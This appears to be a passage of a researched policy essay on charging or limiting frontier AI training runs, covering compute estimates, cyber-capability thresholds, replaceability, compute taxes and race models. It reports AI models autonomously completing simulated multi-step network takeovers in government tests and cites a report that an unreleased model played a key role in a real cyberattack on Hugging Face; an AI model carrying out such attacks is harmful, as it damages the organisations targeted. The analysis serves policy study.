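The table uses Epoch AI's estimates. Those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

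| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 33 | 141.8 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 9.7 | 149.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | no estimate | 161.3 |

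Grok 4 used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored about 3 points lower, though the margins of error overlap. Eight months after GPT-5, DeepSeek V4 Pro came within half a point of it with about a seventh of the compute. A charge per operation would have cost Grok 4's developer about 50 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro's, even though Grok 4 would have posed slightly less risk if risk followed capability.

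The last row shows a bigger gap in the evidence. Epoch's table has no compute estimate for any closed model (one whose developer keeps its settings private) released in 2026, and every model scoring above 155 is a closed model from that year. Outsiders therefore lack the compute figures needed to test whether risk rises with compute for the runs that matter most.

There are also several ways to count compute. Epoch's claim about GPT-5 covers only the final run. If we include experiments, GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than GPT-4.5. Epoch also asks whether the total for a small model should include the training of a larger model that wrote some of its training data. A regulator who charged only for final runs would give developers a reason to move compute out of them.

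Compute also matters after training. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), described in the next part, the same model did better at simulated cyberattacks as the testers let it process more text, and was still improving at their limit of 100 million tokens (short pieces of text). An attacker with a bigger budget could therefore do more harm with a model from the same run.

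Compute may become a better guide. Epoch expected in 2025 that developers would soon run out of cheap gains from post-training and return to larger runs, and that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. But a charge per operation requires proportionality, which is a much stronger claim than the prediction that the best models will use more compute.

### Can one run be pivotal?

The record on Epoch's index rose in fairly small steps, but OpenAI's classification of its models changed more abruptly. Its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that ties safety precautions to what a model can do, has a High level for cybersecurity and a Critical level above it. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that after a few days of tests it could not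 rule out that its next model, Astra, was Critical. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

A model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. In one assessment, Astra built an attack that started when a browser opened a file and ended with the model running commands on the computer itself.

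OpenAI chose where to draw this line, so crossing it does not prove that harm jumped, just as the groundwater ban near Ville Mercier did not prove that the danger there had jumped. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra came out, calls the model a significant step up in cyber capabilities, which is a claim about the model and not only about the label.

Independent tests give some idea of how such a step can come about. AISI built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus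 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

If we look only at who finished, one model seems to have crossed a threshold. If we look at the average number of steps, it went about 40 per cent further than the model before. Both descriptions can be correct, because finishing requires every step to succeed. Suppose that each step succeeds with the same probability, whatever happened at the others, and that one failure ends the attempt:

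| Chance of success at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96% | 27% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Raising the success rate at each step from 90 to 91 per cent adds only about 1.5 percentage points to the chance of finishing, while raising it from 98 to 99 per cent adds about 20. A developer who improves a model's skill at a constant rate would therefore see almost no completed attacks for a long time and then many.

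The real test doesn't quite follow this formula. If it did, a model that averaged 16 steps would succeed at each step about 95.3 per cent of the time and finish about one attempt in five. A model that averaged 22 would succeed at each step about 97.6 per cent of the time and finish nearly half of its attempts. Both models finished less often than the formula predicts, which suggests that a few steps are much harder than the rest, although ten attempts are too few to be sure. A model that learned to get past one hard step would then improve more suddenly than predicted.

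The arithmetic explains why harm might rise steeply, but the steep rise would still be real. A company loses far more when an attacker takes over its network than when the attacker gets stuck halfway. If harm depends mostly on completed attacks, smooth progress in skill produces a damage curve with a steep section, and a training run that takes a model across that section does much more harm than a run of the same size that ends before it.

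The steep section can also move with a company's defences. AISI warns that its simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results don't show whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. If defenders cut the chance of success at each step from 98 to 96 per cent, the chance of completing the attack falls from 52 to 27 per cent. So the same model could be past the threshold for one company and well short of it for another. Adding up the expected harm over many companies with different defences gives a smoother, S-shaped curve, like the one for the river with an uncertain threshold. The smoothing is weaker if many companies rely on the same software, because a single flaw would expose them all.

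The training run may not be the right unit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The increase from 3 to 6 could easily be luck with samples of ten, but the later version also finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concludes that capability can jump without the release of a new model.

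AISI also found that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than this trend. It could not tell whether these results were a one-off break from the trend or the start of a faster one. The size of the jump is also uncertain, because AISI's longest tasks were too easy for the two models.

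None of this evidence identifies a particular run that crossed a threshold of harm, so a regulator would have to work with the probability that the next one will. If she thinks a dangerous threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 16 points of the index, a run that raises the record by half a point has a 3 per cent chance of crossing it, and one that raises the record by 3.4 points has a 21 per cent chance. Expected harm is then proportional to the points added, so she could price it at the margin, as she could price a small contribution to any threshold whose location is uncertain. But a run that doesn't raise the record would have no chance of crossing the threshold, however much compute it used. If tests suggested that the threshold was only three points away, nearly all of the expected harm would come from the next few record-setting runs.

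### Is the run replaceable?

Even a pivotal run may change little if a rival would have crossed the same threshold a few weeks later. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 held the record for almost a year. The next 17 leaders, up to June 2026, held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model that beat the old record, so cancelling either one would not have delayed a new record.

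Seven weeks is probably too short an estimate of how long a rival takes to catch up, because a developer's own next model often ends its lead. GPT-5 lost the record after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, also from OpenAI. In Epoch's table, the first model from another developer to beat GPT-5 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, after 103 days. OpenAI beat Gemini 3 Pro after 23 days, and Anthropic beat GPT-5.4 Pro after 84 days. Rivals have taken from about three weeks to about fifteen to catch up. These figures count only models that the index can score, and a rival may have an equally capable model that it hasn't released.

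The gap was even shorter for the skill AISI tested. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview.

#### What an early arrival costs

The expected cost of a training run depends heavily on how soon another developer would have reached the same capability. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that once a model of a certain capability exists, there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a disaster that costs $10 trillion, for an expected cost of $100 billion a year. If another developer would have reached that capability seven weeks later, the first run adds seven weeks of this risk, at an expected cost of about $13 billion. The expected cost rises to $100 billion if others would have taken a year, and to nearly $1 trillion if they would have taken ten years.

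The run has the same compute and capability in each case, but its incremental harm differs by a factor of more than 70. The difference depends entirely on what other developers would have done, which the regulator can't observe.

The answer also depends on when the danger arises. If the risk comes all at once when someone first crosses the threshold, crossing it seven weeks early does no extra harm unless people would have used the time to prepare. Suppose there is a single 1 per cent chance of the disaster, and each year of work on defences would cut that chance by a fifth. Losing seven weeks of preparation then costs about $2.7 billion, much less than before.

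The benefits of a run are replaceable too. If the model is worth $50 billion a year to its users, getting it seven weeks early is worth about $7 billion to them. The harm is still twice the benefit, because replaceability reduces both in the same proportion. It doesn't reduce the developer's revenue in the same way, since the company that arrives first can win customers who would otherwise have paid a rival. A developer may therefore have a strong reason to go first even when society gains almost nothing from having the model seven weeks earlier.

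#### Open-weight models

A rival's closed model isn't always an equivalent replacement for an open-weight one. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't restrict who uses it. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber skills, and nobody could impose such a limit on an open-weight model with the same skills.

Open-weight models take longer to catch up. Epoch AI estimates an average lag of about four months for January to May 2026, counting an open model as level with a closed one when the difference in their scores could be due to chance. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

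Epoch says the true gap may be larger because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and because closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that open models are 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, and that the gap has grown since January 2025. It cautions that people sometimes test open models through outside services that may run them less well.

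In the invented example, an open release that arrives four months ahead of the next open model would do about $33 billion of harm, and one that arrives ten months ahead would do about $83 billion. A closed run with strict safeguards might do much less harm than either, and an open release that only matches the closed frontier might do more harm than the run that first reached it.

### The first run to a new level

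The commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposal argued that the first training run to reach a new level of capability does most of the harm. A thousand motorists emit about a thousand times as much carbon as one, so the same charge per litre of fuel works for all of them. But the first company to train a much more capable model creates a large risk by advancing the frontier, and each company that later trains a similar or weaker one adds somewhat less. Once the stronger model is out, charging someone a billion dollars to train a weaker one hardly changes the risk.

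The commenter acknowledged that this rests on an intuition that a model's danger depends mainly on its size relative to the best existing model, not on its absolute size. The intuition fits dangers that depend on the best existing model, such as the discovery of a new kind of attack. It fits less well if the danger depends on how many developers have such a model and how careful each of them is. Suppose the first developer to reach the level creates the 1 per cent yearly risk and each later one adds 0.2 percentage points. Five followers would then together add as much risk as the leader, and they could add more if one of them released an open-weight model or had weak safeguards.

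Replaceability also weakens the commenter's argument. The first run crosses the threshold, but if the second would have crossed it seven weeks later, the first is responsible only for those seven weeks. No single run then seems to have caused the resulting level of risk. Each developer can correctly say that the others would have crossed the threshold anyway, just as each small project could have gone ahead if the large one had not started first.

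#### When one run changes what rivals do

A leader's training run may push rivals to move faster, but the calculation so far assumes that they keep to their own schedules. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 the way it did partly because Anthropic's models had been consistently beating its own at coding, and waiting for a larger run would have cost it revenue. In its summary of 2025, Epoch also describes the leaders' small lead as a source of pressure to keep developing better models. The explanation of GPT-5 is an inference about one company's motives, and nobody has measured how many weeks such pressure saves, though a few would be enough to matter.

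Suppose that a run arrives seven weeks early and also leads rivals to reach the next level two months sooner, and that the next level adds another 1 per cent yearly risk. Those two months cost about $17 billion, more than the $13 billion from the early arrival. Counting only the time until a rival catches up would therefore miss more than half of the harm. The harm grows further if each run speeds up the next.

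Restraint can spread in the same way. If a developer holds back, rivals might take its place within weeks, or they might feel less pressure and slow down too. If holding back has a 10 per cent chance of delaying the new level by a year and a 90 per cent chance of delaying it by only seven weeks, the expected benefit is about $22 billion instead of $13 billion. The 10 per cent is a guess, and a careful developer that holds back may leave a less careful one in front.

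Rivals' schedules matter less before release, because a training run can cause harm during development. According to Fortune (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model played a key role in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

A developer that ignores these reactions might decide to pause only when it is far ahead. That is sensible for one company acting alone, since pausing with a lead of seven weeks prevents much less harm than pausing with a lead of a year. But if every developer follows this rule and they are all close together, none of them will ever pause. If three developers were at most seven weeks apart, each would prevent at most about $13 billion of harm by stopping alone until the others caught up. If all three stopped together for a year, they would prevent $100 billion of harm, provided no one else could reach the level in that time. Estimating the harm of one run with the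 others held fixed misses this larger figure, because preventing that much harm requires all three to stop.

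## Setting a charge or a limit on frontier training

Charging each developer for its own incremental harm can go wrong when the first run causes all the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers would each gain 30 from training a new kind of model. The first to train causes the public 200 in harm, and the others add none. The table also shows what happens with more than five developers.

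| Developers that train | Net value to society | Incremental harm of each | Equal share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −170 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | −140 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | −50 | 0 | 40 |
| 7 | 10 | 0 | 28.6 |
| 8 | 40 | 0 | 25 |

Charging each developer exactly the harm it adds can lead to either of two outcomes. If nobody has trained, the first developer to do so would owe 200 for a gain of 30, so nobody enters. If all five have trained, each one adds no harm, because the harm would still be 200 without it. All five therefore owe nothing and stay, and society is 50 worse off than if none had trained.

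Splitting the 200 equally among those who train removes the bad outcome. Five developers would owe 40 each, more than each gains, and each member of a smaller group would owe more, so no developer would train, whatever the others do.

The equal split has its own weakness when training is worthwhile. If all eight developers train, the total net benefit is 40 and each owes 25, so all eight would continue once they had started. But a developer starting alone would owe 200 under either charge, so "nobody trains" remains an equilibrium under both. Two developers starting together could escape it under the incremental charge, because each would owe nothing, but the equal split would require at least seven.

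Splitting the harm equally also gives the wrong result if a developer abroad trains anyway. The harm of 200 then happens whatever the five do, and their training would add 150 of benefit with no further harm. An equal share would deter them from training, while the incremental charge would correctly be zero.

A regulator who has compared the totals can avoid both problems with a flat fee that doesn't depend on how many others train. Any fee above 30 stops all five developers from training, and a fee of 25 leads all eight to train. She needs to know the harm, the number of developers, what training is worth to them, and whether anyone she can't regulate will train.

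She could instead ask developers to report their gains and let them all train only if the sum exceeds 200. To discourage exaggeration, she can charge each one for the net loss its claim causes everyone else, including the public. With five developers, one that claimed 90 instead of 30 would raise the sum to 210 and owe 80. But if two developers colluded and each claimed 100, they would owe only 10 each, and the scheme would fail.

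Without a charge, firms may either race or restrain themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety improves at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the hazard is low, both firms racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not; the reverse holds when the hazard is high, and both are equilibria in between. Faster progress on safety and more patient firms favour restraint. The firms care only about their own profits, so a charge for the public's losses would give them a further reason to slow down.

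### Fees on size and data

In 2023, Sammet and Wale proposed basing a training charge on a model's size multiplied by the amount of data it is trained on. They measure size in parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts, and data in bytes. In the simplest version, the fee is the product of these two numbers and a constant. The constant varies with the type of data, and models below a threshold are exempt. Anyone who trains an existing model further pays for the data they add.

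They set the constant so that ChatGPT, which they took to have 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text, would owe $1 billion. The constant comes to about $127 for every 10¹⁸ parameter-bytes. At that rate, a small medical model with a million parameters and 10 gigabytes of data would owe about $1.27.

Sammet and Wale call their fee Pigouvian, but their calculation does not estimate harm. By their figures, the $1 billion fee is 200 times the cost of the training run, so it is closer to a price meant to stop such runs. The data count is also uncertain. Faivre and Cen say that GPT-3, the model behind the example, learned from about 240 billion tokens, or roughly one terabyte. The example's larger figure probably counts raw text before filtering. A regulator would have to decide whether to tax raw or filtered text, and the choice changes the fee by a factor of about 45.

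Sammet and Wale considered a fee that rises steeply with model size, which could make dangerous models unaffordable and leave smaller ones almost untouched. They preferred a linear fee because nobody knows at what size models become dangerous. Suppose the regulator charges $1 trillion for a model just large enough to be dangerous, and then someone finds a way to build an equally capable model with half the parameters. A linear fee would fall to $500 billion, which still nobody would pay, but a steep one might fall by a factor of a million, to $1 million.

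A linear fee is also easier to enforce. If the fee were the square of the amount of data, a 10-unit run would cost 100, but a developer could pay only 10 by splitting it into ten one-unit runs and claiming they were unrelated. A linear fee comes to the same total either way, so the regulator only has to know how much data each run adds.

The drawback of this robustness is that the fee also applies to smaller models. If the fee on the dangerous model is $1 trillion, the fee on a model with a thousandth of the parameters and the same training data is $1 billion, even though that model may be harmless. The fee has the same weakness as a charge per operation. It also misses much of post-training, which can use a lot of computing and little new text.

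Sammet and Wale would require developers to keep records of model size and data, and operators of AI chips to keep usage logs for at least a year. They acknowledge that companies that have already trained large models would have an advantage, because the tax can't be applied retroactively. Another commenter pointed out that a developer could train in a country without the tax, or train several components separately and combine them.

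### A levy measured against the best model

The commenter who argued that the first run does most of the harm suggested a levy that follows the frontier. It would apply to any new model with at least 30 per cent as many parameters as the best current one, in proportion to how far the model exceeded that threshold. The commenter offered these details only as an illustration.

Suppose the best model has 1,000 billion parameters, so the line is at 300 billion. A developer that trains a model with 2,000 billion pays for 1,700 billion. The line then moves to 600 billion, and a developer that trains a model with 400 billion pays nothing instead of paying for 100 billion. That fits the commenter's argument that weaker models add little risk once a stronger one exists. But a second developer that matches the new leader still pays for 1,400 billion, more than four-fifths of the leader's bill, even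 if it adds almost no harm.

If a levy applied only to the amount by which a run raises the record, the second developer would pay nothing. The order of release would also matter a great deal. OpenAI and Anthropic released record-beating models on the same day in February 2026, and under such a levy the company that published a few hours later could have avoided most of its bill. The regulator would also need to know about unreleased models, since the best one may not be public.

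### The compute taxes proposed in 2026

A compute tax is a levy on computing power, usually on the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. By mid-2026 it had become a mainstream proposal in the United States, though half a year earlier it had come up only in "very select circles", the economist Anton Korinek said, according to Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), a newsletter post by Brian Albrecht.

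Most proposals for taxing AI aim at jobs and revenue. Faivre and Cen list a one-time tax on the stock of large AI companies, which Senator Bernie Sanders proposed as the start of a public wealth fund, and a fund for workers and infrastructure that Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to finance. Virginia lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Gordon and Patel report for the Tax Policy Center, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, that Senator Ron Wyden proposed an excise tax to help the communities and workers that data centres affect most.

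Many objections to these taxes therefore concern jobs and revenue too. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Washington technology-policy institute ITIF, argues that AI is very unlikely to cause mass unemployment and that at most about 8 per cent of jobs are at high risk of automation. It also calculates that labour's share of income, now about 57 per cent, would have to fall by 5 percentage points in one year to reduce tax revenue, whereas it has fallen by about 0.1 points a year over the past 73 years. These figures may weaken the case for a tax to replace lost wages, but they are irrelevant to whether a training run is dangerous.

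The complaint that a compute tax would raise little money doesn't count against it as a corrective charge, which can succeed while raising nothing. A fee of 40 on each of the five developers, for example, collects no money because it stops them all. Gordon and Patel point out that slowing AI conflicts with raising revenue, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use also shrinks its own base.

Gordon and Patel also point out that the base of a compute tax shrinks as training becomes more efficient. This matters more for risk, because a developer could pay less for a model that is just as dangerous.

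#### Could the right tax be a subsidy?

Albrecht's main objection is that a tax on compute raises costs throughout the economy, because compute is an input to drug discovery, weather forecasting, fraud detection and much else. He relies on a result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that governments should avoid taxing intermediate goods and should redistribute from final output instead. That result is about raising revenue efficiently, and it does not rule out a tax on an input that harms other people, such as coal.

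Albrecht then argues that compute may have positive externalities. The industry may learn to make chips more cheaply as it makes more of them, and a technology with many uses leads to inventions whose value its producers don't capture. If these benefits exceed the harm, the right correction is a subsidy. Albrecht doubts his own case, since most of the learning may stay inside Nvidia, the dominant chip maker, and he is sceptical of externality claims in general. He concludes only that a tax isn't obviously right.

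The two effects can call for different policies because they come from different activities. Suppose a unit of ordinary computing brings others a benefit of 2, and a unit in a frontier run brings the same benefit but also causes harm of 10. A single tax rate on all compute would be a compromise between a subsidy of 2 and a charge of 8. A regulator who can tell the two uses apart can apply both. But Albrecht expects any legal definition of taxable compute to be either so narrow that firms relabel their work or so broad that it covers everything with a processor. A definition may be easier to write for a few record-setting runs than for all AI computing, though someone would still have to identify those runs in advance.

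A compute tax may also reduce safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model competing developers in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023). When the developers are alike, a higher price of compute improves safety only if performance scales faster than safety does, and otherwise reduces it. In the same model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants.

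#### Moving the run abroad

ITIF argues that an American compute tax would push investment to other countries and do little to slow AI worldwide. Albrecht makes a similar point, naming Canada and the Gulf states as likely destinations. If ITIF is right, the tax has the same problem as charging a developer an equal share of the harm when a developer abroad trains anyway.

How easily firms can escape depends on what the tax covers. A tax on a country's data centres misses a training run in Brazil, but a charge on the developer wherever it trains, or on anyone who sells the model in the country, could still reach it. Faivre and Cen note that consumption is harder to move than computing. But the tax they give as an example, on the tokens a model processes for its users, would miss much of the training that produces the model. It would also come too late for any harm during development.

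### Putting a price on catastrophic risk

Setting a Pigouvian charge on training also requires an estimate of the harm. Faivre and Cen argue that this is especially difficult for catastrophic risk, because a model's capabilities, the probability of disaster and the expected harm are all speculative before the event. For cyberattacks, it is hard to forecast which capabilities people will misuse or who will misuse them. They suggest excess-profit or windfall taxes for the risks of large models, because these reach the firms that gain most, but concede that such taxes don't price any particular harm. Gordon and Patel add that taxing a true windfall doesn't reduce the investment that produced it. If the government took half of each developer's gain of 30, all five would still train.

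The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), starts from the roughly $10 million that American agencies use as the value of preventing one death. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. He doesn't derive a charge on training runs, but his figures give an idea of its size.

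The United States has about 340 million people, so at $10 million per life, a disaster that killed them all would cost about $3.4 quadrillion. The expected harm from a run is this total multiplied by the amount the run adds to the probability of such a disaster. The table uses the range that Jones considers for the value of a life.

| Added chance of disaster | At $5 million a life | At $10 million | At $15 million |
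|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.7 trillion | $3.4 trillion | $5.1 trillion |
| 1 in a million | $1.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $5.1 billion |
| 1 in a billion | $1.7 million | $3.4 million | $5.1 million |

Disagreement about the value of a life changes the charge by a factor of three, while uncertainty about the added risk could change it by a factor of a million. For a $500 million training run, the estimated cost of Grok 4, the charge would equal the cost of the run if the run raised the chance of disaster by about one in seven million. No existing test could detect a risk that small. The figures leave out people in other countries and future generations, and including them would raise the charge. The figures also assume that nobody else would have created the same risk soon afterwards, and dropping that assumption would lower the charge.

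Jones asks how much society should spend on reducing the risk. In his baseline case, AI brings a one-time 1 per cent risk of extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Optimal spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives a range from 5.9 per cent, if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5 per cent, if people also care about one future generation. Across 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, optimal spending averages 8.1 per cent, but it is zero in a third of them.

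The baseline figure in this draft, dated March 2025, seems too high given its own inputs. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a head and lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000. The model seems to compare ten years of income with a value of life measured in single years. If so, the baseline case would justify no spending, because even a year's GDP, about $85,000 a head, would remove only a quarter of a percentage point of risk, worth $25,000. If the risk were 10 per cent, spending a year's GDP would bring a reduction worth $250,000 and would be easily justified. The conclusion then depends much more on the size of the risk than Jones's range suggests.

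Growiec and Prettner find in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even at the low probabilities they attribute to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But in their comparison the payment removes the risk completely, while in Jones's model much of the risk remains whatever people spend.

A corrective charge should not be set at the best level of spending on reducing the risk. In some of Jones's simulations, that spending is zero because money can't do much about the risk, not because the risk is negligible. The charge would still be positive in those cases, since forgoing the training run may be the only way to avoid the danger.

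Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue for safety research. Such a tax needn't equal marginal damage, but it needs a large base. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones puts the minimum worthwhile spending at 1 per cent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Korinek, whom Albrecht quotes, expects a compute tax to raise only "a little bit of money".

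### Permission and limits on speed

The commenter on the data tax thought a tax suits billions of scattered polluters better than a few AI developers. The commenter preferred an international rule that nobody may train a model more powerful than some measure of the current best without formal permission. One body would then see all the applications, so it could choose between "nobody trains" and "everybody trains" by comparing totals. It would still need an estimate of the harm, but a rough one may be enough, because with five developers the decision is the same whether the harm is 151 or 2,000.

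A government could also limit how fast developers go. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that choose what share of their computing to spend on making models more capable. The race starts with a model that can automate AI engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Finishing earlier than the others improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe would destroy all three companies' stakes.

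| Rule in Gan's model | Share of computing spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The three companies race | 50% | 75% |
| Each bears all of the risk that its own research adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule sets the same share for all three | 0.06% | 6% |

The 75 per cent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is a judgement rather than an estimate. Gan chose other inputs to fit it, so the differences between the rules are more informative than the levels.

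Gan doesn't model a tax, but the second row shows roughly what would happen if a charge covered the risk that each company puts on the other two. The chance of catastrophe would still be more than five times as high as under the common rule, because each company still gains by taking the prize from the others, even though somebody wins it however fast they go. A charge would also have to offset this incentive, or else count the public's losses, which the model leaves out.

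The common rule sets a very slow pace, stretching the race from 18 months to 69. If the rule can delay the finish by only 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is 47 per cent. A single company that adopts the slower pace achieves much less than a rule for all three, because its rivals slow down only partly.

Safety requirements without a limit on speed also reduce risk less than they seem to. When Gan raises the share of computing that every company must spend on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the companies race faster, and the risk falls only to 53.6 per cent. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

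Limits also require information. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes proposals by the AI Futures Project for a monthly ceiling on risk and minimum shares of computing for customers and safety research. Cloud providers can see whether a customer is training or running a model, but it is harder to tell safety research from capability research, and genuine safety research can make models more capable. Gan also cites work by Guerreiro and colleagues showing that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk.

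| Design | What the regulator must know |
|---|---|
| Bill for each run's incremental harm | Harm with and without the run, given what the others do |
| Equal split of the total harm | Total harm, and who else will train |
| Flat fee per developer | Total harm, the number of developers and what training is worth to them |
| Fee on parameters and data | Model size and new data, and how both relate to danger |
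| Levy relative to the best model | The size of the best model, including unreleased ones |
| Compute tax | Which computing counts, who used it and how it relates to danger |
| International permission | Whether total benefit exceeds total harm, and whether anyone is training secretly |
| Common limit on speed | How each developer divides its computing |

Unreleased models make several of these designs harder to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can hide a new capability for a time before releasing it. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds and makes restraint harder to sustain.
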